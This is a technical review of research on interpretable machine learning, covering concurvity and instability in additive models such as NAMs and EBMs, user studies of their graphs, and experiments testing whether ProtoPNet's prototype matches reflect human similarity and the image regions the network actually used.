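A model without pairwise terms can have the same problem if its features depend on each other. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the outcome is y = 2x1. Then a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 predicts y perfectly for any value of a. If a is 1, the model splits the effect equally between the features, and if a is 2, it assigns all of it to x1. If a is 5, the graph for x2 slopes downwards, even though y rises with x2. Training can produce any of these models. An EBM with a low learning rate splits the effect almost evenly, while the split in a NAM can depend on its random starting weights. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that a model whose components are correlated has no unique additive explanation.

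Statisticians call this concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant and a set of functions, not all zero, for which

c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + ... + gp(xp) = 0

in every case in the data. Adding these functions to the model's own curves changes the graphs but none of the predictions. Real features rarely satisfy the equation exactly, but if they come close, the curves become unstable.

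Checking the features for linear correlation does not rule out correlated contributions. In one of Siems and colleagues' tests, x1 was a random number centred on zero and x2 was its absolute value. The two have no linear correlation, but a NAM can learn a V-shaped curve for x1 that matches x2. When the team trained a NAM to predict x2 from both features, the two features' contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

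Siems and colleagues therefore penalise correlation between the contributions themselves. Training minimises

prediction error + λR, where R = (2 / (p(p − 1))) Σ |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))|

R is the average absolute correlation between two features' contributions, taken over all pairs of the p features. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a value of 0 rules out perfect concurvity. In the test with the absolute value, the penalty reduced the correlation to −0.03.

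If x2 is an exact copy of x1, the contributions a·x1 and (2 − a)·x2 are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, unless one of them is zero. The penalty on this correlation therefore pushes the model to keep one feature and drop the other, but the choice between them is arbitrary. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9 and only x1 affected the outcome, the model was more likely to keep x1.

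The team trained 120 NAMs on the housing data, 60 with the penalty and 60 without it, each from a different random start. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households were both large but mostly cancelled each other out. The penalty made both small, but hardly changed the curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features. It also made the importance of each feature vary less between models.

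The penalty also raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64, whereas the errors of the NAM and the EBM in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison differed by less than 1% on the same data. With the penalty, the importance scores for correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude fell into two clusters, because some models relied mainly on one feature and some on the other. A graph in which longitude matters and latitude hardly does may be easier to read, but it doesn't show that latitude has little to do with house prices.

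### Equally accurate models that disagree about race

Different training algorithms can also produce different graphs from the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets. The four best were an EBM without pairwise terms, XGBoost restricted to one feature per tree, splines, and FLAM, which favours flat curves with few steps. Their average AUCs were between 0.864 and 0.866, so there was almost no reason to choose between them on accuracy.

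The graphs differed much more. On the COMPAS data from Broward County, a spline model showed a strong effect of race on predicted reoffending, while a variant of the EBM showed almost none. Their AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.743 for the spline model and 0.745 for the EBM variant. The length of a defendant's stay had no effect in the FLAM model, but in the spline model the predicted risk rose steeply with longer stays.

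The EBM variant was a "best-first" version, which always gives the next tree to whichever feature reduces the error most, whereas the ordinary EBM takes the features in turn. Strong features then absorb effects that weaker, correlated features could also explain. The curve for race in such a model can be flat even when the predictions are related to race, because other features may carry the same information. Chang and colleagues consider the ordinary EBM better for finding bias because it spreads effects over more features, so a reader is more likely to notice them.

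They also found that models relying on fewer features could be less accurate for small groups. On COMPAS, the best-first version's loss (its prediction error) was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them, so this could be chance. The Adult income data give firmer evidence, with the loss 5.2% higher for white people and 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "other".

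Algorithms also differ in the shapes they tend to produce. In the MIMIC-II records, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, so patients just above one may be safer than those just below it. Splines and FLAM missed the dips. Splines also missed the drop at 332 in the lung-function curve, which was caused by replacing missing values with the average, and they underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values.

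Another of their experiments weakens the explanation that treatment thresholds caused the dips in the blood-pressure curve. The team kept the real patients' features but generated new outcomes from a known model, so they could compare each fitted curve with the true one. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Treatment thresholds could not have caused either change. A sudden change in an EBM's graph is therefore a reason to check the records, but is not enough to show that treatment caused it.

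Each algorithm was best at recovering curves of its own kind, so Chang and colleagues scored each one by its worst result across five kinds of true model, on a scale from 0 to 100. FLAM averaged 53.8, XGBoost 52.2, the EBM 38.1 and splines 35.1. Overall, they recommend tree-based GAMs, which did well across the six properties they ranked, but the EBM scored only slightly higher than splines on this measure. An analyst can guard against misleading curves by fitting several kinds of GAM and distrusting any pattern that appears in only one.

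### Showing uncertainty in the curves

A curve drawn as a single line looks equally reliable everywhere, even where the data contain only a few cases. Graphs of EBMs and NAMs can show how much the curve varies among retrained models. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023), Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues instead calculate the uncertainty from a single trained NAM.

The LA-NAM first assumes that each network's weights are probably close to zero. It then approximates the range of weights that are plausible given the data with a bell curve centred on the trained values, known as a Laplace approximation. The bell curve is wider where a small change in the weights would do less to worsen the model's fit, and its width determines a band around each shape function. The variance of the whole score is the sum of the variances of the shape functions, so a doctor can see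 which features make a patient's prediction uncertain.

Each feature has its own number for the strength of the initial assumption, and training adjusts that number to suit the data. If a feature adds little, its number grows and pushes its curve towards zero. This also made the curves smoother than those of an ordinary NAM, which followed noise in a synthetic test and showed an effect for a feature that had none.

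On 14,960 patients from MIMIC-III, the LA-NAM predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.776 for the NAM. Adding ten pairwise terms raised the LA-NAM's AUC to 0.802, close to the 0.806 of LightGBM, a black box. On a second intensive-care dataset, the LA-NAM scored 0.901 and the NAM 0.896.

The LA-NAM made no use of the patients' bicarbonate levels, so its graph for bicarbonate is a flat line. Low bicarbonate is a sign of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but bicarbonate is linearly related to another measurement, the anion gap, and the model needed only one of the two. The graph describes the model correctly but would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that bicarbonate is medically unimportant.

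A reader would not learn this from the bands. To keep the calculation manageable, Bouchiat and colleagues treat the uncertainty in each network as independent of the others, although they acknowledge that the networks may be related. Each band therefore shows how far one curve could move by itself, and leaves out the possibility that part of the effect shown in one curve could instead be attributed to another. The bands also apply to a single type of model, so they cannot show that splines or trees would have produced a different shape.

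### How data scientists and doctors read the graphs

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use these graphs to find faults in a model. Several members of the team had built InterpretML, the software being tested. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then planted examples of those problems in the Adult income data, which come from the 1994 US census.

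Eleven other data scientists each received the altered data, a trained model, a short tutorial and a list of questions. Six used InterpretML's GAM, and five used SHAP with a LightGBM model of about the same accuracy. The table shows how many of the eleven found each problem. The counts combine both groups, so they don't measure how well people read GAMs alone.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the average age (38) replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
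| The data dated from 1994 and might not suit current predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of federal job | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges for weekly working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Ways to improve the model, based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The false ages produced a spike at 38, similar to the drop at 332 in the intensive-care data, but seven people missed it. Eight missed the duplicated education columns, a real example of almost the same problem as the copied feature described above. Each column's graph showed only part of the importance of education, so anyone who read the two graphs separately would have underestimated it.

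Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants in the research could accurately describe what the graphs showed, even with a standard tutorial. Many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced graphs. Participants also leaned towards deploying a model despite noticing suspicious patterns, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

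Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) reported more encouraging results in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, which examined whether doctors could interpret the curves and heat maps of a GA2M. On a seven-point scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain", the doctors' confidence rating was "certain" (n = 96). The researchers concluded that doctors can interpret the graphs correctly and confidently, but that this depends on how complex the graphs are. They also identified several difficulties in reading them.

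The two studies set different tasks. A doctor who can correctly read the risk at age 70 from the graph may still not notice that someone has filled in missing ages with the average. To find that kind of fault, readers have to suspect the data, and the confidence ratings do not measure whether they do.

### Questions that are hard to answer from the graphs

Some questions about an additive model depend on all its curves at once. A refused loan applicant might ask which facts about her were enough to guarantee the refusal, or what is the least she would have to change to be approved. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how long a computer needs to answer such questions.

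In the loan example from the start, the constant is −1.0, and the applicant's two late payments, debts and short credit history add 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a score above 0, and the lowest points on the three curves are −0.8, −0.5 and −0.4. If only the late payments stay fixed and the other two features take their lowest values, the score is −0.7, so the late payments alone do not guarantee a refusal. If the debts stay fixed too, the score is 0.4, and the lender would refuse her whatever her credit history. The late payments and debts are therefore the smallest set of features that guarantees the refusal. Changing one feature could be enough to reverse it, because moving the late payments to their lowest point gives a score of −0.9.

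Both answers require only finding the highest or lowest point of each curve, then ranking the features by how far they can move the score. Those points are easy to find in a table of bins, and a formula gives them for a spline. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding them can be intractable for neural networks and for boosted trees in the general form they analyse.

In the table below, "fast" means computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other labels are classes of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. NP and coNP problems have yes-or-no answers, while #P problems involve counting and are probably harder.

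| Possible values of each feature | Type of curve | Smallest set that guarantees the decision | Smallest change that reverses it | Whether a feature ever matters | Shapley values for a numerical score | Shapley values for a yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | Any | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast | #P-complete |
| A large discrete range | Splines | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast | #P-complete |
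| A large discrete range | Neural networks, boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Continuous | Splines | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | #P-complete |
| Continuous | Neural networks, boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

When features are discrete, a computer cannot quickly determine whether a given feature ever changes a decision, even though its curve is in plain view. A curve that only ranges from −0.01 to +0.01 can still change a decision if some combination of the other features puts the score within that distance of the threshold, and the computer may have to search a vast number of combinations to check whether one does. With continuous features and splines, it only has to check whether the curve is flat.

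Shapley values are easy to compute for an additive model's numerical score because the score is a sum. If the features are independent, as Bassan and colleagues assume, and the curves are centred, each feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve. Shapley values are harder to compute once the score is converted into a yes-or-no decision, but a bank can avoid this difficulty by explaining the logit instead of the decision.

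These results have limited practical effect on EBMs. Bassan and colleagues count EBMs with continuous features among the hard cases, but the InterpretML software bins continuous values, so a finished model belongs in the first row of the table. They recommend binning for other additive models too, along with rounding the coefficients, which makes Shapley values for decisions manageable to compute when features have few possible values. Their fast methods take time proportional to the size of the model.

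NAMs are affected more. Software draws a NAM's graph by running each network at many points, and in principle a narrow spike could lie between two of them. The graph is usually good enough for a reader, but it is not proof that a curve never goes above a certain value. However, the results do not cover pairwise terms, and they describe the worst case, so many actual networks may be easy to check.

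Some of these problems are harder for black boxes. When features take only a few values, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is fast for an additive model, but for ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles it belongs to a class thought to be even harder than NP. With continuous features, NAMs and EBMs keep their advantage only in finding that smallest set.

### Reading a model and reading causes

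Even a stable, purified curve that every algorithm reproduces describes only an association in the data. If the dips in the blood-pressure curve are real, reading them as causal would suggest that a patient just below 200 could become safer by letting their blood pressure rise past it. More likely, the risk drops because doctors treat the patients above that threshold. The low risk at 332 on the measure of lung function and the apparent benefit of asthma in the pneumonia data also reflect decisions by hospital staff.

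Faults in the records also make the graphs misleading. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that missing data and biased labels or variables would cause difficulties for any method applied to large medical datasets, including GAMs. In the COMPAS data, Chang and colleagues could not easily tell whether the model with a race effect or the one without it was closer to the true causes. Fitting the models more carefully would not settle the question, because both fit the same records about equally well.

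The graphs are most useful for showing what to investigate. A doctor who sees a dip in risk at 200 can check whether patients above that level received different drugs. To find out whether the drugs caused the lower risk, researchers would need a randomised trial, or records detailed enough to show who received treatment and why.

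## Tests of whether network similarity matches human similarity, 2020–2022

An EBM's graph can mislead people about causes, but its axis is labeled with something they know, such as blood pressure. ProtoPNet's similarity scores have no such label. A score of 6.5 for a woodpecker's head measures how close two vectors are, but a reader who sees two pictures of heads side by side will probably think it means the heads look alike.

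Chen and colleagues encouraged that reading, since they wanted a form of interpretability that "agrees with the way humans describe their own thinking". In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argued that a ProtoPNet must therefore rate two image patches as similar if and only if a person would. They argued that a prototype and a matching patch explain a prediction to someone only if that person finds the two similar for the same reasons as the network. Otherwise the person would have to make sense of the latent vectors.

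The argument requires a person and a network to agree on which patches are similar, and to do so for the same reasons. On any given set of photographs, they could agree about every pair of patches for different reasons. For example, the person might judge two patches similar because both show a head, and the network because both are red. Agreement is easier to test than reasons, and Hoffmann and colleagues tested it in both directions.

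### A head prototype on a stomach

If patches that look alike to the network always look alike to people, nobody should be able to produce a photograph in which a head prototype matches a bird's stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues produced several. They started with a photograph that a ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match by maximising

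average similarity at the new location − average similarity at the old location

The search method, projected gradient descent, is a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. At each of 40 steps, the software worked out which way to change each pixel to increase the difference above, changed it by 2/255 of the full range, and capped the total change at 8/255. On the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, no value moved by more than 8 levels, and people could not see the change. The team added noise only around the two locations. The attack tried only to move the match, not to change the predicted class as an ordinary attack does, and the network still classified the altered photographs correctly.

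The paper shows one example for each of three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19) and a few more in an appendix. In one, the head prototype matched the stomach with a higher score than it had previously matched the head. This mismatch is obvious without human raters, but the team chose the examples from successful attempts, so they show only that such failures are possible.

In the appendix, the team measured how often the attack works on 200 random test photographs that the network classified correctly. For each photograph, they took the five strongest prototypes and tried to move each match to an arbitrary new location. They counted a success if at least one of the five ended up more similar to the new location than to the old one. The attack succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with the ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The criterion is generous, because one prototype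 in five is enough, the new location need not look absurd to a person, and the network need not keep its original prediction.

The earlier network with whole-image prototypes shared this weakness. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) describes a similar attack on it. Unaltered digits were closest to the right prototypes, but after the attack, the nearest prototypes belonged to the wrong digits.

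### Compressed photographs

The other half of the condition is that the network should rate patches as similar when they look alike to people. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail and leaves traces that people barely notice. They compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species out of 200 to 20% quality and left the rest unchanged, which imitates a dataset gathered from different sources. They trained a ProtoPNet on the mixture, then tested it on compressed test photographs of the 100 species and afterwards on the clean versions.

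In the three examples in the main paper, the strongest prototype's similarity score fell sharply when the network received the clean photograph instead of the compressed version. The team also plotted the 75 highest scores for each photograph, and the top few prototypes for the compressed version were generally not the top few for the clean one. The team did not report an average fall across the test set, so the evidence about similarity scores consists of examples.

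The accuracy figures, by contrast, cover the whole test set. The team trained the networks in the last column below differently, compressing each training photograph with a probability of 50%, regardless of species.

| Backbone | Same 100 species compressed in training and testing | Same training, clean test photographs | Random compression in training, clean test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
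| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The whole fall in accuracy between the first two columns must come from the species with compressed training photographs, because the other half had clean photographs in both tests and their accuracy could not change. Accuracy on the compressed half therefore fell by 63 to 72 percentage points, about twice the overall fall, if the halves are about equal in size. The networks had evidently learned that traces of compression narrow the choice to 100 species.

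A reader would not have discovered this from the explanations. The display for a compressed photograph showed a plausible part of the bird, a similar-looking prototype and a high score, with no sign that compression had contributed to the score. A NAM or an EBM could reveal the filled-in lung measurements in the intensive-care data because that feature had its own graph. ProtoPNet has no separate term for compression, so the effect of compression is hidden in the similarity scores.

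### What the remedies cost

Hoffmann and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. They used adversarial training against crafted noise, which adds such noise to the training photographs so that the network learns to classify them correctly despite it.

| Backbone | Accuracy on clean photographs, standard training | Accuracy on clean photographs, adversarial training | Successful attacks on matches, standard training | Successful attacks on matches, adversarial training |
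|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 56.3% | 99.5% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training stopped most of the attacks but lowered accuracy by about 20 points, far more than the few points by which ProtoPNet had trailed ordinary networks in 2019. Training with randomly compressed photographs had a much smaller effect on accuracy. On clean photographs, it ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.6 compared with training only on clean ones. The similarity scores for the example photographs also became less erratic, but the problem did not disappear.

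The team presented its results as a call for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They considered the success of crafted noise unsurprising and were more concerned about compression, since anyone who combines data from several cameras or scanners could unknowingly have the same problem. A faulty match is easy to notice in a picture of a bird but much harder in a medical scan. They suspected that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound would cause similar failures, but tested only JPEG compression and only on birds.

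Later researchers tested the robustness of prototypes more systematically. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced a score for how often a prototype stays on the same body part after noise is added, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) extended the attacks to the prototypes themselves.

### Explaining why a prototype matches

Even when a person and the network agree that two patches are similar, the reasons for the match may differ. A prototype that shows a white pelican's head and beak could represent the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to find out. They change one visual property of a photograph, run the network again, and measure how far the similarity score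 falls. They test five properties:

- For hue, they shift all the colours, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
- For saturation, they blend the photograph with a grey version of itself.
- For contrast, they blend it with a uniform grey.
- For shape, they bend it along a wave.
- For texture, they smooth away fine detail.

To compare the five changes fairly, the team adjusted their strength until each moved the training photographs by the same average distance in the backbone's latent space. They also kept the changes small, because a heavily distorted photograph could make the network behave erratically.

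The fall in similarity for one photograph is the property's local score. Its global score, which describes the prototype in general, averages the local scores over all the training photographs and gives more weight to those that contain the prototype:

global score = Σ (fall in similarity × original similarity) / Σ original similarity

Suppose a hue change lowers a beak prototype's similarity from 4.0 to 2.0 in one photograph, and from 0.5 to 0.4 in another that shows no beak. The plain average of the two falls is 1.05, which understates how much hue matters for beaks. Weighting each fall by the similarity before the change gives an average of 1.79.

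When Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy, hue, shape and texture mattered a lot for some prototypes and little for others, while saturation and contrast had only moderate effects. Some prototypes did not represent what their pictures suggested. One showed what most people would call webbed feet, but its shape score was low and its hue score high, and the photographs of other species that matched it best showed red feet. Another appeared to represent a red eye, but its best matches from other species included birds with black eyes, and they shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. The team also found 63 pairs of identical prototypes within species, so some explanations counted the same resemblance twice.

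These scores are a post-hoc explanation of the network's built-in explanation. Like LIME, the method only measures how an output changes when the inputs are altered. It can detect only the properties that someone thought to test, so a network that relied on JPEG compression might at best appear to rely on texture. The properties also overlap, since smoothing a photograph to remove texture can blur shapes too.

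Nauta and colleagues point out that the scores are also difficult to check, because nobody knows the true reasons for a match and asking people would show how humans judge similarity, not how the network computes it. They instead inspected examples and recalculated the global scores from the test photographs. They reported no significant difference between the two sets of scores, but their p-values are tiny, which would normally indicate that the sets do differ. The red feet and striped eyes are more convincing, because a reader can check them against the photographs.

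### The HIVE study

None of these experiments asked people to use the explanations. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021; conference version 2022), in *HIVE*, did so in 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in all. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most had little knowledge of machine learning. On the bird photographs, the team compared ProtoPNet's explanations with those of three other methods:

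- Grad-CAM is an attribution method that produces a heat map of the regions that contributed to an ordinary network's prediction.
- BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, so its heat map is part of its calculation.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, in which each branching point tests whether a prototype is present.

In the agreement task, each participant saw ten predictions, five of them wrong, each with one explanation, and rated their confidence that each prediction was right. In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four species side by side and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The team hid the species names because a participant who recognised a bird could ignore the explanation. The last row of the table covers only photographs that the networks had classified correctly.

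| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct species picked from four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed about 60% of the wrong predictions on average across the four methods. They did best with ProtoPNet, but still believed slightly more than half of its wrong predictions. Part of ProtoPNet's advantage may have come from showing photographs of the predicted species, which a heat map doesn't do. When Kim and colleagues added three such photographs to the BagNet explanations, participants believed 55.6% of BagNet's wrong predictions and 83.6% of its correct ones. Compared with ProtoPNet, the first figure was almost the same and the second was ten points higher.

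In the distinction task, the post-hoc method, Grad-CAM, clearly beat both prototype networks. This casts doubt on the claim that built-in explanations are easier to use, but the displays did not give participants equivalent information. The *Supplementary material for HIVE* explains that the team scaled the four Grad-CAM heat maps together, so participants could see which one was strongest. For ProtoPNet, they removed the similarity scores, weights, totals and activation maps, and shuffled the prototypes. They wanted to find out what people themselves considered similar and to keep the task manageable, but without the numbers participants could not see which species scored highest. They also simplified ProtoTree, asking participants to make only the last two decisions in a tree of up to ten steps.

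Grad-CAM's lead also depended on the network being right. When the network had misclassified a photograph, participants picked the correct species 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The team did not run this version of the task with the prototype networks.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its matching region, on a scale from 1 to 4. For ProtoTree, these ratings were almost uncorrelated with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they used one of the networks that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained and found rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Negative values indicate agreement in this case, apparently because the network's best match has rank 1. Neither ProtoPNet correlation was statistically significant, and the team concluded that human and network similarity differ.

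That conclusion is weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what one would expect from only ten data points, probably one for each rank. With so few points, a correlation of −0.52 can fail to reach significance, so the result doesn't settle whether network similarity agrees with human similarity.

The participants seem to have understood how a ProtoPNet is meant to work. They gave the prototypes of the species they chose an average rating of 2.9 and those of the species they rejected about 2.0. They also valued the explanations, even though they had often believed wrong predictions. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving.

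Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that their participants were paid online workers, not ornithologists or doctors. Researchers still use similar tests. In *DisParQ* (2026), for example, participants see a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and guess which region the network matched to the prototype.

### Matches in ordinary photographs

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised the design of HIVE. They argued that people may interpret a four-point scale differently and that ProtoPNet's rectangles can include areas that did not contribute to the match. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the strongly activated areas and asked simpler questions. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and similar animals, using photographs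 without crafted noise.

In one experiment, participants saw two matches at a time and said whether one, both or neither showed similar regions. They judged the regions similar in 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43.0% of TesNet's, the highest rate of any network tested. All the matches came from the prototypes that mattered most for the prediction, so weak matches that hardly affected the result do not explain the low figures.

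In another experiment, participants saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, with a number for each prototype's species and a confidence level, and guessed the network's prediction. For ProtoPNet, they were right 96.0% of the time. But Davoodi and colleagues included only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision, and participants could often have found the answer by counting species numbers without looking at the pictures. Together, the two results suggest that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up its comparisons, even though they reject most of those comparisons.

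### Robustness or interpretability?

Researchers disagree about whether matching a head prototype to a stomach is a failure of the explanation or only of the network. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, give a reason to think it is only the network's failure. They discuss tests that judge an explanation method unreliable when a slight change to a text alters the explanation but not the prediction. The change to the text may have altered how the model reached its prediction, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. This can happen even when the prediction stays the same, since a model with two possible outputs would often give the same one even if it reasoned at random.

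The same reasoning applies to ProtoPNet. After the team added the noise, the latent patch at the stomach was the closest to the head prototype, and the network used that similarity score, so the explanation was faithful even though the calculation had gone wrong. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, accordingly treat the experiment as a test of continuity, or whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. They hold that the design guarantees the correctness of the reasoning, apart from the pictures that represent the prototypes. Jacovi and Goldberg, too, treated continuity as only an assumption.

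The argument that the explanation is also at fault rests on why such noise works. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people, and that adversarial examples exploit them. If a ProtoPNet's backbone relies on such patterns, they also affect its scores for unaltered photographs, so a match between two heads may depend partly on something nobody can see. The noise would only expose that dependence. The theory is contested, notably in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023).

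The experiment with crafted noise undermines the claim that a high ProtoPNet score means what a person would call a resemblance, but not the claim that ProtoPNet's scores are the ones it uses. It cannot show how often high scores fail to match human judgments of resemblance in normal use. The compression experiment and the 40% acceptance rate are better evidence of that, because neither involved an attacker. If a hospital scanned most of its sicker patients on one machine, a ProtoPNet could learn to rely on traces of that machine while its display, with every number correct, showed one lesion matched to another.

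Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on these networks and their successors and listed the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved. They note that the gap is hard to close partly because a match does not show whether the network compared colour, shape or texture. Showing several example patches for each prototype helps, but readers still have to guess what the patches have in common.

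## Tests of whether the highlighted patch is what the network used, 2021–2024

Anyone judging whether two highlighted patches look alike must assume that the network compared those patches. ProtoPNet enlarges a prototype's 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the peak. The rectangle marks the patch the network compared only if each cell of the map depends mainly on the pixels at the same place in the photograph. Between 2021 and 2024, several teams tested that assumption, mostly by changing pixels and recording how the similarity score changed.

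### How much of the photograph affects one cell

The receptive field of a cell in the latent grid is the area of the photograph whose pixels can affect that cell's vector. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell nominally covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, but its receptive field is much larger because almost every layer of a convolutional network widens it.

VGG-16, one of the backbones that Chen and colleagues used, has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks. All filters are 3 by 3, and each block ends with a pooling layer that halves the width of the grid. A filter in the first layer covers a width of 3 pixels. A filter in the second covers three neighbouring outputs of the first, which together depend on a width of 5 pixels. Pooling doubles the spacing between neighbouring outputs, so the width covered grows faster in later blocks. The table follows this calculation through the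 network.

| Block | Convolutional layers | Width of receptive field after the block, in pixels | Spacing between neighbouring cells, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 212 | 32 |

A cell in the middle of the final grid therefore depends on a square of 212 by 212 pixels, about 90% of the photograph and 44 times the area of the nominal square. Much of a corner cell's receptive field lies outside the photograph, but the rest covers 30% of the image. The three extra layers of VGG-19 widen the field to 268 pixels, wider than the photograph. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) describe the receptive field as the entire image for all three families of backbone that ProtoPNet used, which is nearly true even for VGG-16.

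A pixel inside the receptive field can affect the cell, but in practice its effect may be very small. Pixels near the centre usually matter more because more routes through the layers connect them to the cell. The size of the receptive field therefore shows that a rectangle could be wrong, but experiments are needed to find out how often it is. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

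### A yellow square on the stop signs

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, tested ProtoPNet's maps on a network with a known fault. Using a dataset of five classes of traffic signs, they added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training set. The trained network recognised 100% of the test stop signs with the square but only about 6% of those without it, so it had learned the square instead of the sign.

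If the built-in maps were accurate, someone could use them to find and delete the prototypes that represented the square. None of the maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, but two came close. Deleting those two prototypes cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, which seemed to confirm the maps. Gautam and colleagues then retrained the last layer, which changes only the weights of the remaining prototypes, and accuracy on those signs went back up to 88.8%. Accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square, although their maps highlighted other places.

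This evidence consists only of accuracy figures, so it doesn't depend on any rival method of drawing maps. It is also consistent with the size of the receptive field, which is large enough for a cell over the letters of a stop sign to depend on a square stuck below them.

In another version, the team put the square on 15% of the training stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. This imitates a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a trigger causes a chosen mistake. The network recognised 96.0% of clean stop signs but only 1.0% of those with the square. The maps suggested that a single speed-limit prototype was responsible. Deleting that prototype raised accuracy on signs with the square to only 6.5%, and retraining the last layer then lowered it to 2.5%.

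To see what the prototypes did respond to, the team adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces an output back to the pixels. The method starts with the output's value, called its relevance, and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those two get relevances of 4 and 2. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

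The adapted version, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), starts from one prototype's similarity score. All of the score goes to the cell with the best match, since max pooling discarded the others. PRP then divides it among the 128 numbers in that cell's vector:

share of number c = (1 / (dc + ε)) / Σk (1 / (dk + ε))

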